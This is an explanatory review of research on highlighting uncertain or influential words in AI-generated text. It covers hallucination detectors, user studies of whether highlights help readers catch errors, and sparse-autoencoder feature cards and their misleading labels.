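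When text appears word by word, highlighting also lags behind the errors. The detector in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) flagged errors 11 to 13 tokens after they began, counting only the errors it caught. A simpler probe with the same false-alarm rate took 31 tokens. Even with the faster detector, the reader may have read most of a false claim before any of it is highlighted.

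### SpanUQ

Single words are often too small a unit to judge, and a score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Northeastern University developed SpanUQ, a probe that scores the uncertainty of phrases that each carry one piece of information. In their example, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", "Polish physicist" gets an uncertainty of 0.08 and "the Nobel Prize" gets 0.12, while "1901", which should be 1903, gets 0.81.

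To train it, the researchers collected 20,000 questions and requests and had a model write one main answer and 20 further answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into separate claims. It then judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The claim's label is

uncertainty = contradictions ÷ (contradictions + supports)

so a claim that nine answers contradict and three support gets 0.75, and the eight that don't mention it have no effect. The probe learns to predict these labels from the model's internal activity while it writes the main answer. In use it needs only that one answer, and it adds less than 3% to the time the model takes.

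Across five open models, SpanUQ's AUC was between 0.908 and 0.944. This measures how well the probe predicts whether a model's other answers would contradict a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, because nobody checked the facts when making the labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tested it against the facts. Five outside annotators judged 2,000 phrases from Qwen3-14B's answers, had to cite an external source for every judgement, and found 18.6% of the phrases false. The table shows what would happen if each method marked the 20% of phrases it scored as most doubtful. The last column is calculated from the error rates in the paper.

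| Basis of the highlight | False phrases in the unmarked 80% | Share of all false phrases marked |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 55% |
| Spread of token probabilities | 15.2% | 35% |
| Agreement among ten answers | 16.1% | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 29% |
| Random marking | 18.6% | 20% |

SpanUQ clearly does best, though the comparison puts the agreement and stated-confidence methods at a disadvantage because they gave every phrase in an answer the same score. SpanUQ would mark 400 of the 2,000 phrases, of which about 204 would be false. It would leave another 168 false phrases unmarked. Only one annotator judged each phrase, so some of these judgements may be mistaken.

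### Why confident errors escape

The annotators' judgements also show where SpanUQ's training labels go wrong. A label below 0.5 means that most of the answers that mentioned the claim supported it, but 8.6% of phrases with such labels were false. Because most phrases have low labels, these errors account for about 147 of the roughly 373 false phrases in the sample, or two in five. Zhang and colleagues call them confident hallucinations, and the probe learns from the training labels to treat them as safe.

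Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activity may still contain signs of doubt that its answers do not express. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give reason to expect only limited help from these signs. They had two small open models complete simple factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". If Obama's name often appeared near the word "Chicago" in a model's training text, the model may write "Chicago", although Obama was born in Honolulu. For a person it has almost no information about, it may write a plausible city.

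The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking information from the person's name from reaching the point where the model writes its answer. If blocking it changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as coming from a learned association. They then tried to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3 8B.

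| | Errors from a learned association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Best probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Token probability was no better than guessing at detecting errors that came from a learned association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something it has learned, and that recalling a false association looks much like recalling a fact. The probe still scored 0.69, so the activity carries some information about these errors.

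Errors from learned associations were also more common on familiar subjects. These errors made up 1% of all answers about people and things with few Wikipedia readers, and 14% of answers about the most popular ones. Everyday questions are often about familiar subjects, so highlights may work worse in ordinary use than on tests full of obscure names. The advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat could have been an error of this type, since health writing often recommends eating less fat. However, the study covers only small models and sentences that state a single fact, and outside researchers can't repeat it on commercial models without access to the models' internal activity.

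### Looking the claims up

A program that searches for evidence can catch an error even when the model that wrote the answer had high confidence in it, because the program does not rely on that confidence. It splits the answer into claims, searches for documents about each one, and uses a language model to check whether the documents support the claim. This is slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

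The web-search program that labels the training data also makes mistakes. Obeso and colleagues tested theirs by planting 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. It found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered names, dates and similar items. The training labels therefore contain errors at roughly these rates, which limits how good the resulting probes can be. A newer search-equipped model might label the data more accurately.

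Citations are easier to check, because a literature database can show whether a paper exists. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that was given 100 fabricated citations. It labelled 66 as probable fabrications, 28 as partial matches and six as verified. A "verified" label on an invented paper is arguably worse than no label, since it gives the reader a reason to stop checking.

### What an unmarked phrase means

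Every method except document search leaves a phrase unmarked if its score falls below a threshold, without comparing the phrase with a source. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold of about 0.3 for medical or legal review, 0.5 for customer-facing assistants and 0.7 for creative writing. A phrase with a score of 0.4 would therefore be highlighted in a hospital's software but not in a shopping assistant, even though the evidence about it is the same.

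Some unmarked text may have no score. SpanUQ can pick out at most 32 phrases in an answer. That is enough for most of the answers in its tests, which averaged about 15 phrases, but a long report could contain many more claims. Omissions are a problem for all these methods because there is no word to highlight when the model fails to mention something, such as a drug interaction.

Zhang and colleagues warn that people who see a partly highlighted answer may reasonably assume that the rest has been checked. They recommend that designers tell users in the interface that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness, and avoid any visual style that makes unmarked text look verified. A program that looks claims up could also use separate marks for "supported by this page", "contradicted by this page" and "not looked up", a distinction that highlights based only on the model's own signals cannot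 make.

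## Do highlighted words help readers find errors?

Highlighting doubtful phrases does not necessarily help readers catch more errors, even though detection software can often pick out those phrases better than readers can. Readers still have to notice the highlight, work out what might be wrong and find out what is right. Experiments comparing text with and without highlights have had mixed results. In one, highlights doubled the share of people who made the right choice despite an error. In another, they made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

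### Coloured numbers in a car search

The clearest success for highlighting comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 120 people in the United States chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each of three rounds, they compared two SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. They looked up the measurements with a search tool that ran on GPT-3, an early language model.

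One group saw the tool's answers as plain text. Another saw each measurement in green if the model had given it a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlights. In the first two rounds, the tool was mostly right and all three groups chose well. In the third round, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement, which the second and third groups saw in red. Of the people with plain text, 26% chose the right vehicle, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

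The gain came mostly from people asking the tool again. Among participants with highlights whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once, five out of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second round, when the first answer was right, and 15 out of 31 did so in the third, when it was wrong. Only two of the 19 comparable participants with plain text followed up in either round. The highlights therefore made people check more, mostly when there was an error to find. The three groups rated the tool's reliability about equally, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the effect.

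However, the test strongly favoured the highlights. The researchers gave GPT-3 the true measurements for every query except the first in the third round. Wrong numbers therefore tended to be red, and anyone who asked again got correct figures. A real search tool might repeat its mistake, or give a wrong number a high probability. Even so, more than 40% of people with highlights chose the wrong vehicle. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 93% of people with an ordinary search engine got a similarly difficult comparison right.

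### Improbable code and code that needs changing

The highlights in the car search used token probabilities, which can be low for correct words. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared these with edit probabilities. A token's edit probability is the share of programmers who change or delete it while getting a piece of code to work.

The researchers started with faulty solutions that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had written for short programming tasks. They gave each solution to six programmers and recorded which tokens the programmers edited. Another 30 programmers then corrected three solutions each, with up to ten minutes per solution. Each person worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens that at least four of the six had edited, and once with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below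 0.694. The researchers chose this threshold so that both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

In one task, the code was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-probability highlight fell only on that "0". The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", which often begin a new block of code, where the model could have continued in many ways.

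| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens highlighted | Often-edited tokens highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Share of tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by people without highlights | – | 77% | 54% |

The last two rows separate the effect of the colour from the effect of which tokens were chosen. Colouring the often-edited tokens made programmers considerably more likely to change them, but colouring the improbable tokens made almost no difference. Programmers therefore do not simply edit whatever is coloured.

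It is less certain that the better highlights led to better code. The difference in tests passed was not statistically significant, though with only 30 participants the study could easily have missed a real effect. Programmers were clearly faster with edit-probability highlights than with low-probability ones, but their speed advantage over working without highlights was only marginally significant. The time limit may have hidden part of that advantage, since 70% of participants ran out of time without highlights, compared with 44% with edit-probability highlights.

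These highlights also required six people to correct the same code first. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could use records from their coding tools to train a program to predict edits. But such records include only the errors that people noticed, and an error that all six programmers missed would have an edit probability of zero. This would be a bigger problem for medical or legal answers, since readers who cannot check a false sentence will usually leave it unchanged.

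### More agreement without better judgement

Villavicencio and colleagues tested highlights on people who could not easily judge the answers. The 192 participants were adults in the United States, nearly all with degrees and none with medical jobs. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions after reading GPT-4o mini's answer to each one. Four of the model's answers were wrong. For example, it wrongly said that US regulators had approved the drug dupilumab for chronic rhinosinusitis, a sinus disease, before approving it for asthma. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

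The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and another saw improbable words shaded red. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. The fourth saw a single score for the whole answer.

Word highlights raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. The researchers also report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers, which are enough to calculate the other measures in this table.

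| Uncertainty scores on | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 47.2% | 0.99 | −0.42 | 37% |
| Words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 0.97 | −0.69 | 40% |
| Reasoning steps | 81.6% | 50.6% | 0.89 | −0.46 | 38% |
| Whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 0.57 | −0.45 | 42% |

Word highlights made people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling which ones were right. Sensitivity was about 1.0 with and without highlights, while c, the response criterion, moved further below zero. With highlights, people accepted about six more of every 100 right answers and eleven more of every 100 wrong ones. The increase was smaller for right answers because people already accepted most of them without highlights.

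The published margins of error are wide enough that d′ could have changed by nearly 0.4 in either direction, but the shift in leaning is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's statistical model gives slightly different acceptance rates, but the resulting d′ values of 0.90 without highlights and 1.02 with them support the same conclusion. The low sensitivity with a whole-answer score may be due to chance, because Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions in how strongly acceptance depended on whether the model was right.

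Accuracy did not improve in any condition. It was 65.7% without scores and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them, and the differences were not significant. Participants also rated their confidence in the model's answers on a five-point scale. They rated right answers 1.4 points higher than wrong ones without scores, but only 0.6 to 1.0 points higher with them.

Scores on reasoning steps hardly changed how often people accepted answers, but they reduced checking. The estimated rate of clicking on links fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the rate of searching the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. The researchers suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Checking less did little harm to accuracy in this study, perhaps because checking was not very effective. Some links were broken, and one participant who reported checking carefully still got half the questions wrong. Checking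 less could harm accuracy much more where good sources are easy to reach.

### Do people like highlights?

Highlights do better in studies of what readers like. For *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer and a source text that the researchers told them to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer first, then six versions with factuality scores, which show how well each part of an answer agrees with the source. Each version used one of three designs, applied to either phrases or single terms: colouring every part on a scale from red to green, colouring only the low-scoring parts, or showing the scores as numbers.

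The scores were more reliable than any real product's because the researchers knew where the errors were. In the first experiment, they wrote an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong and scored it by hand. In the second, they inserted errors into correct answers to a medical question and a workplace question. A program then scored each part by its similarity to the original answer.

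Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase. On a seven-point scale, it raised trust in the system from 2.6 to 3.3 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. It also made the answer seem easier to check, but in the second experiment the increase in that rating, from 4.8 to 5.0, was small and not statistically significant.

Neither experiment measured whether the colours helped anyone find errors. Participants rated the accuracy of the plain answer once, before they saw any scores, and never had to say which statements were false. Trust rose even though the colours showed many errors. Do and colleagues suggest that people who had already noticed the errors were reassured to see the scores match them. In both experiments, people who had first rated the answer as inaccurate gained trust, while those who had rated it as accurate lost some. But people who give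 unusually high or low ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time, which could produce much the same pattern.

In a much larger experiment, highlights made people less willing to trust or share AI summaries. *Human Trust in AI Search* had 4,927 people in the United States read Google's AI summaries, some with low-confidence text highlighted in orange and some with high-confidence text also highlighted in green. The paper concludes that both high- and low-confidence highlights had this effect, but it did not test green without orange. Readers had no source text beside the summary to check the colours against, which may be why the highlights mostly raised doubts.

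### Did the highlights fall on errors?

The four experiments on particular kinds of highlight differed in how the researchers chose which text to colour and in what readers could do after seeing the highlights.

| Study and highlight | Basis for the colour | What readers could do next | Effect on finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, numbers | Token probability, set up to match the errors | Ask again and get the right figure | Correct choices rose from 26% to 53–58% |
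| Vasconcelos and colleagues, improbable code | Token probability | Edit the code and run tests | No benefit found |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, often-edited code | Other programmers' corrections | Edit the code and run tests | Faster work, no significant gain in accuracy |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, words | Token probability | Open links or search the web | No gain in accuracy |
| Do and colleagues, phrases or terms | Comparison with a known correct text | Read the source text | Not measured |

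Both the most successful highlights and some of the least successful used token probability. In the car search, the software coloured only measurements, each of which had one correct value, so a low probability was a more useful warning there than on a word like "return" in the code.

Prose gives a model even more freedom in its wording than code does. The answer about dupilumab was wrong because it said the asthma approval came after the other approval, but it then gave two paragraphs of possible reasons for that order. Most of those words could have been different without changing the answer's accuracy. Shading them would do little to help a reader find the one word, "after", that reversed the facts.

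Scores for whole answers avoid this problem but can still be misleading. The dupilumab answer had an uncertainty score of 87%, while an equally wrong answer, that deep vein blood clots are a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella, scored only 42%. Villavicencio and colleagues kept misleading scores because they wanted to test the signals that real systems produce, so their results do not rule out a benefit from more accurate highlights.

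Newer detectors could probably supply these. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a language model told to mark errors in text. Its marks overlapped with 75% of 10,066 passages that human annotators had labelled as hallucinated. When GPT-5.4 sorted the missed passages by cause, it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the annotators, so the detector may have missed fewer real errors than the 75% suggests. But any overlap counted as a success, and marks that were too long exceeded the annotators' by 23 words on average, so a reader would still have to find the error within the highlighted text.

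### Could readers act on them?

Readers who find a doubtful passage still have to correct it. In the car search, this was easy because anyone who asked again got the right figures. The programmers could run tests to see whether a change worked, but some still did not know whether to delete the highlighted code, add something to it or rewrite the whole line. On average, the programmers were neutral about how useful even the edit-probability highlights were. Across all conditions, those with less than a year of Python experience passed about 8% of the tests, while those with more than five years passed 52%.

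Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tried giving readers more guidance. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two long AI-written texts, such as biographies or scientific explanations. In one text, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens system marked particular phrases, ranked them by importance, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check. Both versions used the same underlying signals, and participants could make only five checks per text.

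With sentence labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error. With U-Lens, this fell to 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. But the accuracy of their judgements rose only from 62.5% to 72.5%, and the study was small enough that this difference was not significant. Almost every passage they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so they must have misjudged or failed to resolve about a quarter of the errors it had pointed out.

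The medical experiment was even harder in this respect, because participants had to find reliable sources, understand them and apply them to a precisely worded question. Highlighting the right word would have shown them where to start, but they would still have had to do this research.

### How much text should a highlight cover?

Highlighting single words can clutter the page. The programmers interviewed by Vasconcelos and colleagues worried about having too many small highlights, but they also disliked the idea of one score for a whole block of code because it would not help them find the error. Some suggested scoring each line or each group of lines with a single purpose.

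Do and colleagues found a similar preference. In their first experiment, 53% of participants preferred scores on phrases and 27% preferred scores on single terms. In the second, participants rated answers with every term coloured as harder to check than plain text (4.2 compared with 4.8 on the seven-point scale), and answers with a number for every term as harder still (3.6). The texts in the second experiment had 17 or 39 scored terms, compared with ten in the first, so the amount of colour may have overwhelmed people.

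The medical experiment directly compared scores for words, reasoning steps and whole answers, but it cannot isolate the effect of the size of the unit scored. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the others came from the model's stated confidence. Words were shaded, reasoning steps appeared in a diagram, and whole answers had a bar. People who saw the diagram may have clicked fewer links mainly because it set out the arguments so neatly, rather than because of the size of the units. U-Lens used the same signals as the sentence labels it was compared with, but it added explanations and a ranking as well as finer marks, so that comparison does not isolate size either.

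A phrase is probably the best length to highlight in most factual text. It can contain one complete claim, such as an event and its date, which gives the reader something definite to look up. The evidence is mainly about which highlights people preferred and how efficiently they checked the text. No study here showed that readers catch more errors with phrase highlights than with shorter or longer ones.

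### Do readers take unmarked text as approved?

Several of the programmers said they assumed unmarked code was correct. One explained, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". Zhang and colleagues warn about this assumption, which would be reasonable with a spellchecker but is risky when highlights miss many errors.

The programmers' behavior was less worrying than their comments. Those who saw edit-probability highlights left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. The published rates imply that programmers without highlights left about the same share of those tokens unchanged, so there is no sign here that the highlights made people neglect the rest of the code. However, these programmers could find many unmarked errors by running tests, which readers of ordinary text cannot do.

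The base 7 code also lacked a step for one special case. The tests did not cover that case, and no highlight could mark a missing step. Three of the nine people with edit-probability highlights submitted the code without noticing, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. This mistake was not clearly more common with highlights, but those who made it with edit-probability highlights finished sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights. With so few people, this is at most a hint that they stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlighted code.

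Six of the 18 people who used U-Lens also raised concerns about concentrating on the marked phrases, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Unshaded words may have reassured people in the medical experiment in the same way, which would help explain why they accepted more wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret the shading as local reassurance, but they did not test this explanation directly.

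Colour might also make an answer look more carefully prepared, whatever the colour means. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) highlighted the facts in an answer that came from the question, and the matching facts in the question. The highlights did not mark doubtful claims. They cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise right answers, but made them more likely to believe wrong ones. A reader could see that the model had used the facts in the question and miss a mistake in how it used them.

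To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same error in two copies of a text, one with highlights only on other passages and one with no highlights. If readers missed the error more often in the highlighted copy, researchers could test a third copy with colours unrelated to accuracy. This would show whether readers had taken the lack of a highlight to mean the passage was accurate or had simply been impressed by the display.

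## Can readers use highlights that claim to show why the model decided?

An importance highlight marks the words that most influenced a model's decision. It can look exactly like an uncertainty highlight, but it means something different. Suppose a program gives a 99% probability that a hotel review is fake, mainly because the reviewer keeps writing "my". Every "my" gets an importance highlight, although the verdict is hardly in doubt. For another review, the probability might be close to 50%, but the most influential words would still get the same colour. A reader who takes the colour as a warning will misunderstand both displays.

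Designers hope that readers will compare the highlighted words with their own idea of what should matter. If a program labels a review fake because of the hotel's name, a reader has good reason to reject the label. But this works only if the reader knows which words should matter, and people who cannot check an answer often don't know that either.

### Shaded words in hotel reviews

Importance is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, a simple program that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, trained one to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that paid online workers had written. It correctly classified 87% of the 320 reviews they kept for testing. In each review, they shaded the ten words with the largest weights, using darker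 blue for larger weights. The shading did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

Groups of 80 people then judged the same reviews, 20 per person, with different kinds of help.

| What people saw with the review | Share of reviews they judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The program's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the program is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
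| (The program alone) | 87% |

Without help, people did no better than guessing, so they resemble readers who cannot check an answer. Adding shaded words to the program's verdict raised their accuracy by more than ten points. But the program was much more accurate than they were, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. With the shading, they followed it 78.7% of the time. Someone who followed it equally often, but at random, would have judged 71.2% of the reviews correctly, only slightly fewer than they did.

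The same figures imply that people shown shaded words accepted about 79% of the program's right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones, a d′ of roughly 0.2. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The shading therefore seems to have mainly changed how readily people accepted the program's verdicts, right or wrong.

Lai and Tan also tried shading words at random. People then followed the program 73.4% of the time, which was more often than with the verdict alone but less often than with the real shading. People evidently responded to which words were shaded, but part of the effect came from having any shading at all. Even a statement that the program was only 50% accurate made people follow it more.

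Shading words without showing the model's verdict improved accuracy slightly. Lai and Tan suspect the practice examples caused this improvement. One example was a fake review with many highlighted uses of "my", and one participant reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

### When the AI is no better than the person

People in the hotel experiment would have done best by copying the program's answer every time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the same was true of other studies in which explanations had seemed to help. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and tested whether the two together could do better than either alone.

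Their experiments had 1,626 participants. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered law-school admission questions with explanations in prose, which the next section covers. The AI for the reviews was a neural network, which has no fixed weight for each word, so the researchers used a method called LIME to find the important words. LIME repeatedly removes words from a text, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

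On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw importance highlights were right 88% of the time. On every task, people with the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone, and explanations brought no significant further gain.

The average combined two opposite effects. When the AI was right, highlighting the words that supported its recommendation tended to make people more accurate. When it was wrong, the same highlights made people less accurate on the beer reviews, and prose explanations made them less accurate on the law-school questions. On book reviews, however, people with highlights did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people,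 who may then have learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after every review whether they had judged it correctly, which readers of AI-generated text seldom do.

Better highlights did not help much either. In one version, a researcher picked the most convincing phrase by hand, and when the AI's confidence was below about 89%, the display also marked the best phrase for the opposite answer. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw this version found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate. Marking the opposing phrase made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they still had to find the right answer themselves.

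The highlights may have had little to add to the AI's confidence score. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who took more care when the score was low would have been careful with nearly all the reviews the AI got wrong.

Both experiments used classifiers that chose between two answers, and people could read the whole text being classified. A language model's answer has many parts, and the words that influenced it may be in the question or in a source document. Researchers have built importance displays for language models, but tend to test them differently. In *CafGa* (2025), for example, participants picked the explanation they found most helpful for understanding how the model decided and whether it was correct. This task did not measure whether they recognised more wrong answers.

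### From marked words to internal features

An importance highlight shows which words mattered but not what the model detected in them. Researchers use internal features to try to identify what the model detected. They start from the list of numbers that a probe reads for each token. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, which "fires" on a token when the entry is above zero.

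If x is the original list for one token, the autoencoder computes the features h and then uses them to rebuild the list as x̂:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard method, training adjusts the weights and constants to make this quantity small:

Σ(x − x̂)² + λ × Σh

The first part is the error in the rebuilt list. The second part grows with the total strength of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer active features, which are easier to inspect, but makes the rebuilt list less accurate.

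In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) applied an autoencoder to a model that sorts news articles by topic. The autoencoder turned 768 numbers per token into 6,144 features, of which only eight could fire at once. They found features that fired on sports statistics, on Nintendo consoles and on discussion of hostages.

### How a label gets its score

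The autoencoder produces features without names, and there are too many for people to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe single neurons (the units of a neural network) in an older model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to autoencoder features.

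The early labels were poor. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of 0.147 out of 1 for neurons in one layer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the labels GPT-4 was most confident in.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use a more recent version of the method in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They sort documents into bins by how strongly a feature fires in them. They show a language model ten of these documents, with the relevant words marked, and it writes a label of up to 20 words. They give a model the label and 50 documents and have it predict which bin each document came from. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins, which ranges from −1 to 1.

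A small example shows the calculation. Suppose there are five documents, ranked from 1, where the feature doesn't fire, to 5, where it fires most strongly. Using only the label, the model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Two documents are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2. With n documents and differences d, the score is

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.90

This is close to 0.892, the score of a real label, "the word 'thorough'". In one of the autoencoders that Dugan and colleagues examined on academic peer reviews, only 22,332 of 65,153 features (34%) had labels that scored above 0.7.

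### Feature cards in a detector of AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues used these features to build a detector that classifies a text as written by a person or an AI. It does not measure accuracy, but its interface is a good example of how software can show features to a reader.

The user pastes in a text, and the detector displays its verdict beside the text. Cards below the verdict show the features that contributed most, some towards "AI" and some towards "human". Each card gives the feature's label, the label's score, the size of the contribution, and how often the feature appeared in human and AI-written training texts. The interface also shades the words where these features fired, with stronger colour for stronger firing. Pointing at a card leaves only that feature's shading.

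The detector computes its verdict by adding up the contributions shown on the cards, so they are more than a rough guide to its decision. It first discards every feature whose label scores below a threshold that the user can change, then combines the remaining features in a weighted sum, as a linear probe does.

To test whether the labels matched what the detector responded to, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled feature at a time. If the labels and contributions are right, removing a feature with a large contribution should change the verdict most. The rank correlation between a feature's contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. Users can therefore learn a good deal about this detector from the cards, especially for peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues did not test whether people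 made better decisions with the cards.

### What trained users could not tell

Kerrigan and colleagues watched five PhD students use their feature display, SAEfarer. The students all did research on machine-learning interpretability or explainability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial and practice, each spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

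The students liked the tool, but even with their training they had trouble interpreting what it displayed. For each feature, it showed short extracts from articles, which sometimes had too little context to make clear what the feature represented. Students could paste an extract into a test box to see whether the feature fired again, but the result often didn't match the original display because words outside the extract had also affected the original result. They could see that a feature fired on a particular word, but had no reliable way to test their explanation of why.

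Some students looked at features that fired on articles the model often got wrong, and thought its mistakes were reasonable. From the feature display, without the full article, they could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article's topic was mislabeled in the dataset. Readers have to make much the same decision about an AI-generated answer.

Weak firing also caused confusion. One feature fired strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle but also fired weakly on "shuttled" in a sentence about food and on "Enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would give the feature a neat label that didn't fit the weak ones.

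This pilot collected five specialists' opinions about the tool and did not measure how well they judged anything. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes another tool for exploring features and reports a study with 12 computer science students, all of whom had taken part in research on language models. Like the pilot, the study tested whether people could understand and use the system.

No known experiment tests whether lay readers judge a text's accuracy better when they can see labelled features. The results for shaded words give some reason to worry. If random shading makes people more willing to follow a program, a card with a plausible label and a score to three decimal places could easily have a stronger effect, whether or not the card is informative.

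### How a feature card can mislead

A label can misdescribe its feature even when the label has a high score. Dugan and colleagues show the detector's output for an AI-written text about a newborn baby with anaemia, using only labels that scored above 0.85. The label of the most influential feature described stock phrases that AI models use "when declining personal questions". The text did not decline any question, and the label's feature had fired on words such as "Please note that". The feature contributed 2.10 of the total of 2.14. Without it, the detector's probability that an AI wrote the text would have fallen from 89% to about 51%. The verdict was correct, but a reader who relied on the label would have misunderstood the reason for it.

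Some label errors are hard for the scoring method to catch. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it will still score high if the test documents contain few other uses of "stop". In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found that about half the labels they examined were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only a correlation.

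A feature may also fail to fire on cases that its label covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by showing a language model 15 passages on which a feature had fired and asking for ten similar ones. They then measured the share of new passages on which the feature fired, which they call its sensitivity (unrelated to a reader's d′). Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

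When people compared 62 of the new passages that had failed to trigger a feature with that feature's original examples, they rated 79% as indistinguishable, close to the 83% for genuine examples, so the failures were not simply due to bad imitation. The test may be too lenient, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed more context than a short extract provides.

One known cause of these gaps is overlap between features. A mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Larger autoencoders had more of these problems on average. A reader who sees no card for "harmful request" therefore cannot conclude that the text contains no harmful request, just as an unmarked phrase in an uncertainty display may still be wrong.

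Even a full list of accurately labelled features can leave out much of what the model is doing. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) tested how much the autoencoder loses by replacing a model's internal activity at one layer with the version rebuilt from its features, then letting the model continue. If the features captured everything that mattered, the model's predictions would stay the same.

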